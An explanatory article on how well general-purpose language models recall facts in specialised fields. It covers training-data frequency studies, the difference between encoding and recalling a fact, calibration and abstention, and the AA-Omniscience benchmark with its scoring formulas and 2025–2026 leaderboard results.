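# How well general-purpose language models know specialised fields: history, ancient texts, culture, law and medicine

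## How a language model holds knowledge and how that knowledge is tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by running a learning procedure over an enormous collection of writing, called the training data, which includes web pages, books, encyclopaedias, news and computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on general-purpose models, which are offered for any task, so the same model can draft a letter, correct a program or answer a question about Roman land law. A specialised model has learned mainly from the texts of one field, such as Greek inscriptions or clinical notes.

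People now routinely ask general-purpose models about history, law, medicine and local custom. In these fields, many facts are rare, disputed by experts, or based on evidence in languages that few people read. How much a model knows about these fields, and how that knowledge can be tested, depends on how the model learns facts.

### What prediction leaves behind

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The learning procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token.

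A language model learns facts because they help it predict text, not because anyone enters them by hand. For example, a model that knows English can predict that a place or a date will follow "Alan Turing was born in", but it needs the fact itself to favour London over Leeds. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3, a large model of its day, assigned London a probability of 83%. What a model can output in this way, without looking anything up, is its stored knowledge, which many papers call parametric knowledge.

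Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe training as lossy compression, in which the parameters keep only part of the information in the training data. Their small models, trained on invented biographies, first learned what birthplaces and employers look like in general, and only later which of them went with which person. A model can therefore produce a plausible answer well before it has learned the correct one.

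A database either holds an entry or doesn't, and a query for a missing entry comes back empty. The entry can include its source, and an editor can correct a mistake in that entry alone. A language model instead gives some probability to every continuation, true or false. When Razniewski and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with "Alan Turing married", the most likely continuation was "Sara Lavington", though Turing never married. Wikidata, a public database, explicitly records that he had no spouse. For the town where Turing died, GPT-3 produced Warrington instead of Wilmslow. The researchers suspected that reports of a memorial plaque on Warrington Crescent in London caused the error, but they could not confirm it, because the model's parameters keep no record of which document contributed what. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but methods for tracing an output back to training documents remain immature,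 as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Recall also depends on how a question is asked. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) describes one form of this, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to produce "B is A". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where the rock band Oasis played their first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The paper therefore distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if, given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, it supplies the fact correctly in more than half of its attempts. It *knows* the fact only if it also passes that threshold on every one of several questions, which use different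 wordings and run in both directions. Letting a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call thinking, helps it recall some of the facts that it encodes but does not know.

A language model can produce a fluent sentence whether or not it learned the relevant fact in training. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace this to the difference between patterns and arbitrary facts. Models learn spelling and grammar well because the same patterns recur everywhere, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. If the birthday is missing from the training data, the model can still write a sentence about it and fill in a plausible date. A false statement presented as fact, such as an invented date or court case, is called a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove that prediction creates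 a pressure towards such errors even when every training document is true, so cleaning up the training data would not be enough to eliminate them.

Developers use further training to teach models to decline questions they can't answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in one version of Claude, the company's model. The model declined by default, but internal signals for a familiar name turned that default off. This could happen even when the model had no other information about the person, and it then produced an invented answer. Minor historical figures who share a name with famous ones seem likely to cause this error.

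### Why specialised fields get thin coverage

Commagene was a small kingdom on the upper Euphrates, in what is now south-eastern Turkey. Its king Antiochus I built a sanctuary with colossal statues on Mount Nemrut in the first century BC. Photographs of the statues are common on travel websites, but the evidence for what happened to the throne after Antiochus died is limited to a few passages in ancient writers, some inscriptions and coins, and the scholarly work on them, much of it in German.

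Facts like these belong to the long tail, the many facts that each appear in few documents, and models recall them less reliably than famous ones. This is partly because few people have written about them, and partly because much specialist writing never reaches the training data in usable form. Excavation reports and local court records may exist only on paper, or as scans that software reads badly. Journals and legal databases often require a subscription. The shortage is worse in some languages. The body of Hittite and Sumerian text grows very little, and a living language with few readers may have few web pages on any subject, and even fewer on its speakers' inheritance customs.

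Experts also have knowledge that they seldom write down. Someone who has read inscriptions for thirty years may see at once that a letter shape is too late for the date a colleague proposes, and a village may have no reason to record who serves whom first at a funeral meal. Scanning more documents will not capture this kind of knowledge. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these causes explains a particular gap in a model's knowledge, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data.

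### Closed books, blanks and confidence

The simplest way to examine a model's stored knowledge is a closed-book test, in which the model receives only the question. The name goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which contrasted it with the older practice of supplying an article that contains the answer or letting the system search for one. Commercial legal research tools rely on retrieval, which means searching for documents and giving them to the model before it answers. Retrieval changes what a test measures, because a wrong answer may come from a search that missed the right document or from the model misreading a document it was given. A poor closed-book score is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform with a good collection of documents to search, and a score obtained with retrieval is weak evidence of what the model knows without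 it.

A model can also leave the question unanswered. *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines this abstention as refusal to answer, and includes partial forms such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Whether abstaining scores better than guessing depends on the marking. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. With probability p of being right, an answer earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p exceeds 75%. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, don't penalise wrong answers. Any guess with some chance of being right then scores better on average than abstaining, so developers who select models by their scores favour those that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can take the penalty into account when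 deciding whether to answer.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is a finer-grained idea than abstention, which is all or nothing, or nearly so. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast. Researchers read a model's confidence from the probabilities of its tokens, from a percentage stated on request, or from hedges in its wording, and these can disagree. A calibrated model need not be accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. In specialised fields, overconfidence is the more likely problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are overconfident on average, and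 most overconfident on hard tasks.

Contamination can spoil any of these measurements. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, define it as unintended overlap between training data and test data, which makes a model look more able than it is. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists paraphrases, translations, teaching materials and written-up solutions among the ways test questions get into training data without being copied word for word, and new tests spread across the web soon after release. In a test of stored knowledge, the model is supposed to have seen the facts in training, so contamination occurs when it has also seen the exam question with its answer.

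### One minor ruler in three formats

Mithridates II succeeded his father, Antiochus I, as king of Commagene in the 30s BC, though historians disagree about the year. The table shows how an imaginary model might do when asked who succeeded Antiochus in each of the three common formats.

| Format | What the model receives | Its output | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The question and four names: Herod the Great, Mithridates II, Phraates IV, Tigranes the Great | Mithridates II | Right |
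| Short answer | The question alone | "His son Mithridates" | Right, if the marker accepts the name without its number |
| Rubric | A request to describe the succession | A paragraph that names Mithridates II as Antiochus's son, gives 38 BC as a firm date and adds an invented coronation | 5 points out of 7 |

Choosing the right option here is almost no evidence that a model knows about Commagene. Anyone who knows that Herod ruled Judaea, Phraates ruled Parthia and Tigranes ruled Armenia can find the answer by elimination, and a blind guess is right one time in four. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that multiple choice tests picking an answer, which is easier than producing one. They trained a small model on the options alone, without the questions, and it scored 39% on MMLU, a popular benchmark where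 chance gives 25%. The options help some models more than others. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the gap between scores with and without options on the same news questions was about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, and they can also detect facts that a model recognises but cannot produce. Their scores can be misleading, though, when one answer is correct more often than the others. If "no" is correct for 80% of the items in a yes-or-no test, a model that always outputs "no" scores 80%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing accuracy separately for each possible correct answer and averaging the results. In this example, the model gets 100% on the "no" items and 0% on the "yes" items, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

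Short-answer questions stop a model from finding the answer by elimination, but they are harder to mark. "Mithridates", "Mithridates II" and "the son of Antiochus" may all deserve credit, and no list can cover every acceptable wording. Evaluators now often have a second model compare the response with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues found that recent models agree with human markers about as well as human markers agree with one another. A model could still guess the right name, because Antiochus's father was also called Mithridates and royal families of the period often named boys after their grandfathers. Right-or-wrong marking also doesn't show how bad a mistake is. "Antiochus II" would be a sensible error and "Herod" a hopeless one, but both would score zero.

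A rubric is a list of criteria, written by experts, against which a marker checks a free-text answer. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that each criterion should be explicit and that different markers should be able to check it independently. In the Commagene example, the rubric might give 4 points for the name, 1 for the family relationship and 2 for saying that the year is uncertain. The model's paragraph doesn't say that the year is uncertain, so it gets 5 of the 7 points. It loses no points for inventing a coronation, because the rubric has no criterion against invented events. Real rubrics are longer (those in *Xpertbench* (2026) have 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task), but they still don't penalise errors that no criterion covers.

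A total score can also hide who marked the answers and how. *ExecRubrics* (2026) observes that criteria such as "does not overstate certainty" leave much to the marker's judgement. The marker is often another language model, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a rubric's text, without the answer being marked, predicts such a model's verdicts better than chance. This association may arise because some criteria are harder to meet, but it is still a reason for human experts to re-mark a sample before anyone relies on the score.

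### Three questions to keep apart

Closed-book tests give limited evidence of whether a model holds a fact, as the Commagene example shows. A model may pick the right name out of four by eliminating the others, and a model that fails on one wording of a question might have answered correctly with another.

Tests also need to measure whether a model leaves questions blank or reports low confidence on the ones it tends to get wrong. This needs its own measurement because a model can answer accurately without doing this well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

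Testing a model on its own cannot show whether the people who use it end up better informed. People leave details out of their questions, skim the reply, or stop at the first sentence that sounds right. They also take confidence as a cue. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise research in which people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. A student who reads "probably Mithridates II, but check a history of Commagene" may well learn more than one who gets a firm answer from a model with a better score, particularly when the firm answer is wrong.

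## How often a fact appears in training data, and whether the model can recall it

Few documents record who ruled Commagene after Antiochus I, which is one reason to expect a language model to get the answer wrong. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured how strong this effect is by counting the training documents relevant to thousands of quiz questions and comparing the counts with the models' accuracy. The models tested are now obsolete, but later studies of rare facts still build on the experiment.

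### Counting relevant documents

The researchers needed models with public training data, so they mainly used the GPT-Neo family, with up to 20 billion parameters, and the BLOOM family, with up to 176 billion. They ran the English training data through an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

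They then ran the linker over two standard question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and picked one entity from each question and one from its accepted answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are Dante and Florence. A training document counts as relevant if it names both.

A document can name Dante and Florence without mentioning his birth, so counting documents that name both entities is a crude measure of how often a fact appears. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something useful. Counting both entities together still works better than simpler counts. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, counting either entity alone did not predict accuracy.

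The models answered from stored knowledge after seeing four sample questions with answers. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model got 25% of questions right when the training data had about 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when it had about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

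The researchers found that human annotators on Natural Questions were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects aren't simply harder. This is only weak evidence, because the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them and didn't need to remember anything.

### Removing documents and adding facts

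The better evidence comes from retraining. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of English web text. They grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained and sampled 100 from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had only a few.

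This suggests that the documents caused the accuracy. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the new model also had less training and was slightly worse in general, which may explain some of the drop.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment that added facts instead of removing them. The researchers invented 2,048 facts (for example, that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles) and mixed paraphrases of them into the training data at different rates. Models that had seen no paraphrases scored around chance on multiple-choice questions about these facts. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 exposures to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200.

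### A famous fact and an obscure one

The document counts in this table are invented for illustration. The other figures apply the TriviaQA results to them.

| | Dante was born in Florence | Mithridates II succeeded Antiochus I of Commagene |
|---|---|---|
| Documents naming both entities | 10,000 | 10 |
| Documents with enough information to answer (33%) | About 3,300 | About 3 |
| Expected accuracy of the largest BLOOM | Over 55% | About 25% |

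Accuracy rises by about 30 percentage points over three tenfold increases in the number of documents, or roughly 10 points for each. If historians put another 90 documents about the succession online, the expected accuracy would rise only from 25% to about 35%.

The 25% is an average over many questions with similar counts, so it doesn't mean that BLOOM would name Mithridates in one attempt out of four. The count could also be wrong, since an entity linker might confuse Antiochus of Commagene with Antiochus I of the Seleucid Empire, a much better-known king.

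### Larger models, or a document to read

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.98). Extending the line to human accuracy gives a model with over 10¹⁸ parameters, more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The models used to fit the line differ in size by a factor of only about 300, so the result suggests that the required size is impractically large but is not a reliable forecast of the exact number.

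A newer estimate is much lower. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1, according to whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. They found α = 1.48 and β = 0.46. By this fit, making a model ten times larger improves its references about as much as choosing a topic with 1,600 times as many publications. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores.

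DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic. The comparison probably overstates the effect of rarity, because the model must list ten references on each topic, and there are over a million correct answers for climate change but only 32 for rural dropout.

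Small models filled gaps in their recall by repeating the same surnames. Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

Retrieving relevant text helps a model answer questions about rare facts, and takes fewer resources than making the model larger. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions. With the passage supplied, accuracy fell as the number of relevant training documents rose, the reverse of the usual pattern. In a more realistic test, a keyword search program chose three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The models still beat their scores without retrieved text at every level of rarity, although the program was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for rare subjects. Wikipedia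 could answer these questions, but a search program can't retrieve an excavation report that exists only on paper.

### How many facts fit in a model

Another question is whether a model has enough capacity to store the long tail of rarely mentioned facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured the stored information in bits. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely possibilities. The invented people had 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one takes about 16 bits.

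"Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" reports that models could store about 2 bits per parameter when training exposed them to each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a birthday takes up the equivalent of eight parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than the paper's estimate of the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter.

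Junk text in the training data reduced models' capacity for rare facts much more than for frequent ones. With seven parts junk to one part useful text, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times in training, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. A large model can therefore fail to learn a rare fact even when it has plenty of room for it.

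Other researchers get quite different capacities:

- Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random data that gave about 0.8 bits.
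- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained their models too little. With up to 40,000 exposures per fact, the network width needed to memorise a set of facts grew only with the logarithm of their number.

Basareh and colleagues got their result with tiny networks and at most 49,920 facts. Their models also include a table with a row for every name. This table grows with the number of facts, so the saving in total parameters is smaller than the saving in width.

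Larger models score better on questions about obscure facts, though no one can yet calculate how many facts a commercial model holds from its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote questions at seven levels of obscurity, chosen so that models could not work out the answers by reasoning. Across 93 models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size, whereas scores on reasoning tests have improved quickly at a fixed size. Li's scoring treats "I don't know" as a miss, so it underrates cautious models.

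### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether wrong answers come from missing facts or from failed recall. They used their distinction between encoding a fact and knowing it.

Small models often lacked the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98%, but without thinking they could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts.

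The largest models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones directly but only 63.3% of the rare ones. In current models, failed recall may therefore explain some of the drop that Kandpal and colleagues observed for rare facts.

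The same may not hold for specialised fields. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and even an unpopular page there is easier to learn from than a footnote in a German journal. The encoding test also gives the model about a hundred words of the original passage, which may help it infer some answers. A fact about an inscription that only two articles discuss may well be missing from the model altogether.

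### Whether more reasoning time helps

In Calderon and colleagues' study, thinking let reasoning models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of them by 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for popular facts.

Reasoning can help a model answer even a question with no intermediate steps, such as "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons, one of which is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, which added computation but no information. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%.

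The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and supplied the related facts without the answer, and the model again got it right.

This method can fail because the model may invent the related facts. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, against 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

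Letting a model reason for longer helps much less than letting it reason at all. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions, giving them progressively more time to reason. Most did not become consistently more accurate, and some gave more false answers. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on one test were on questions it had left unanswered when it reasoned less. In one example, the model's reasoning began with "maybe in 2005", added invented details, and ended by treating 2005 as fairly certain, but the answer was wrong.

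Other results point to a modest benefit from thinking. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking and found an average gain of 2.3 percentage points, but no gain on the most obscure questions. In *GIM* (2026), a test that covers several kinds of task, raising the thinking budget from medium to high helped about half as much with world knowledge as with logic. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't by default use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could, and that further training can make them better at it.

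### Rare facts that a model may still know

Kandpal and colleagues' curve describes averages, and a low count is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can't recall a particular fact. An entity linker finds names but misses phrases such as "the team" or "his hometown", so counts can be too low. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled these indirect mentions throughout English Wikipedia and trained small models on the result. How often the question's entity and the answer's entity appeared together still predicted accuracy better than page views did. But between one training checkpoint and the next, a model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared ten times or fewer, and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared over 1,000 times. Wording may partly explain this, since the model did better on frequent facts when the text named both entities explicitly.

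Counts in one language also miss what a model has learned in another. BLOOM was trained on many languages, but Kandpal and colleagues counted only English documents. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models can recall some facts that are rare in one language because they learned them in English, particularly when the names are similar in both languages, as "France" and "Paris" are in English and French. For *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers made sure that certain entities appeared only in the English part of a model's training data, then tested the model in Persian. The transfer score was 39.9%, so most of what the model had learned in English was not available in Persian. German scholarship on Commagene might therefore improve a model's answers in English, but such transfer is unreliable.

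Finally, a model may be able to work out a fact that it has never seen. Basareh and colleagues found that their networks needed less space for facts that followed from others, such as relations that hold in both directions. The traditional Chinese calendar, which names days in a repeating cycle of sixty, provides a harder test. Few documents give the name for an arbitrary date, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate it. In *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026), Qwen3 models' recall of a traditional table associated with the calendar rose from 2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92% at 32 billion. But only two models, both using thinking, calculated day names better than a program that always gives the most common answer.

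Whether a model can produce a rare fact depends partly on whether it can infer the fact from other information it has learned. It might work out the meaning of an unfamiliar Greek compound from its parts, as human translators often do, but it cannot work out what a court decided from the name of an obscure case.

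## Six thousand expert questions across six professional fields

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of professional knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Models must rely on facts they learned in training, such as that the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case, was in Faulkner County. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, released it in November 2025. The test's 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics.

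For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose fields where people increasingly use language models and the work depends on precise facts. These fields account for 44% of US wages. According to the launch announcement (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), stored knowledge matters even when a model can search, because the model needs it to choose search terms. For example, programmers use "MCP" for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, but a model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

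### How an automated agent writes the questions

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions, and people reviewed the results. The agent started from a recent, authoritative source, such as a product's official documentation, and turned a fact from it into a question with one short answer, usually a name, number, date or place. It then removed questions that were too similar to others, too ambiguous or too easy. The researchers judged difficulty by testing each question on models from several companies.

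The agent can sometimes repair a vague question. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a case that the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries, decided in 2020. It discarded other questions, including one that asked for the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, which would test knowledge of a web page rather than of programming.

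Fewer than 2% of the questions have answers that first became public in 2025, so models with older training data are at only a small disadvantage.

### Marks and formulas

Each model receives the topic, the question and an instruction to give only the answer. If it doesn't know, it should make that clear, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then compares the response with a reference answer and gives one of four marks. Jackson and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton:

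| Response | Mark |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partly correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted |

The researchers chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the marker because it agreed with human marking more closely than three other models did. The marking instructions it was given are not entirely consistent. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference answer is 28.

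Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained answers. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

index = 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The researchers also report accuracy, which is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly, and a hallucination rate:

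hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

Of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, this rate is the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one. It is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are false. A model that knows very little could still have a rate near zero by abstaining whenever it doesn't know the answer.

Accuracy minus the index gives the percentage of all questions that the model answered wrongly, so readers can calculate any one of the three published measures from the other two.

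### Launch scores

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about 49% of all questions, so its index was about 39 − 49 = −10.

Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 48%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 31% of all questions, for an index of about 5. The published index, without these rounding errors, is 4.8, the highest of the 36 models. The only other models to score above zero were GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

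Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, is a more extreme case. It answered 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was only 26%, which gives an index of about −6. It therefore ranked above GPT-5, which answered more than twice as many correctly.

Whether that ranking makes sense depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone who can check every answer in a minute might prefer GPT-5, while someone who will copy the answer into a contract would probably do better with Haiku.

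### Scores in autumn 2026

Newer models soon passed these scores. Gemini 3 Pro took first place shortly after the launch because of its higher accuracy, despite an 88% hallucination rate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, it scored 16 with 56% accuracy, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 33 with 55%. Accuracy barely changed, but wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22%.

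GPT-5.5 later reached 57% accuracy, the highest so far, but Artificial Analysis gave it an index of only 20. On the last leaderboard for the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, compared with 39% for the best models when the benchmark launched.

By then many questions had become too easy to separate the leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which leaves them out. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, some of them new, and excludes the 600 the company had published. GPT-5.6 Luna now marks the answers, and the index is called the Net Score, with the same rule of one point gained or lost. Models score 2 points lower on average than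 on the original version.

The table shows four models' scores on version 1.1, taken from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (the current leaderboard) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last two columns apply different penalties to the same answers. All figures except the Net Scores are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net Score | If a wrong answer cost half a point | If it cost 3 points |
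|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 54 | 56 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 57 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 57 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 47 | 42 |

Carbon leads although it answered fewer questions correctly than either Claude model. Its score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% give an accuracy of (54 + 11) / 1.11, or about 59%, which differs from the published 58% only because of rounding. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 got about 10 more right than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. About 7% of Carbon's definite answers were wrong, compared with about 24% of Fable 5.1's.

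Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same Net Score, but Argon left about half the questions without a full answer, whereas Fable 5.1 answered nearly all of them. The Net Score alone is therefore little help in choosing between them.

The order also depends on the size of the penalty. With a half-point penalty, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a possible future rule, the first three models score almost the same. With a 3-point penalty, both Gemini models are far ahead. Models might answer differently if the instructions stated these penalties, so the last two columns are only a rough guide to how they would score under other rules.

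Small gaps are also uncertain because scores depend partly on which questions are on the test. With 3,000 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points. The 2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be chance, but Carbon's 6-point lead is unlikely to be.

Three newer models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, now hold the top places on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives their overall ranking but not their scores on AA-Omniscience.

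### Differences by field and by size

At launch, no model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in the combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. These models are now out of date, but the variation between fields is a reason not to choose a model for legal work by its overall score.

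The published comparison between fields uses a colour scale that runs from the worst to the best model within each field, so it shows which model did best in law but not whether models in general know law better than medicine. The 600 public questions include too few from each field to compare them reliably.

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose developers publish their size, larger ones were more accurate, as the relation between model size and recall of rare facts would suggest. But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Some much smaller models from Nvidia, one with only 9 billion parameters, also scored higher than others of similar or larger size.

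General ability was also a poor guide to AA-Omniscience scores. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's overall index at the time, but scored low on AA-Omniscience because they often guessed. The leading models of October 2026 still did better at reasoning than at recall on HLE-Diamond, a separate set of 1,000 difficult questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions and 58% of the knowledge questions right. GPT-6 Astra also got 78% on reasoning, but 50% on knowledge.

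### What the scores can't tell a user

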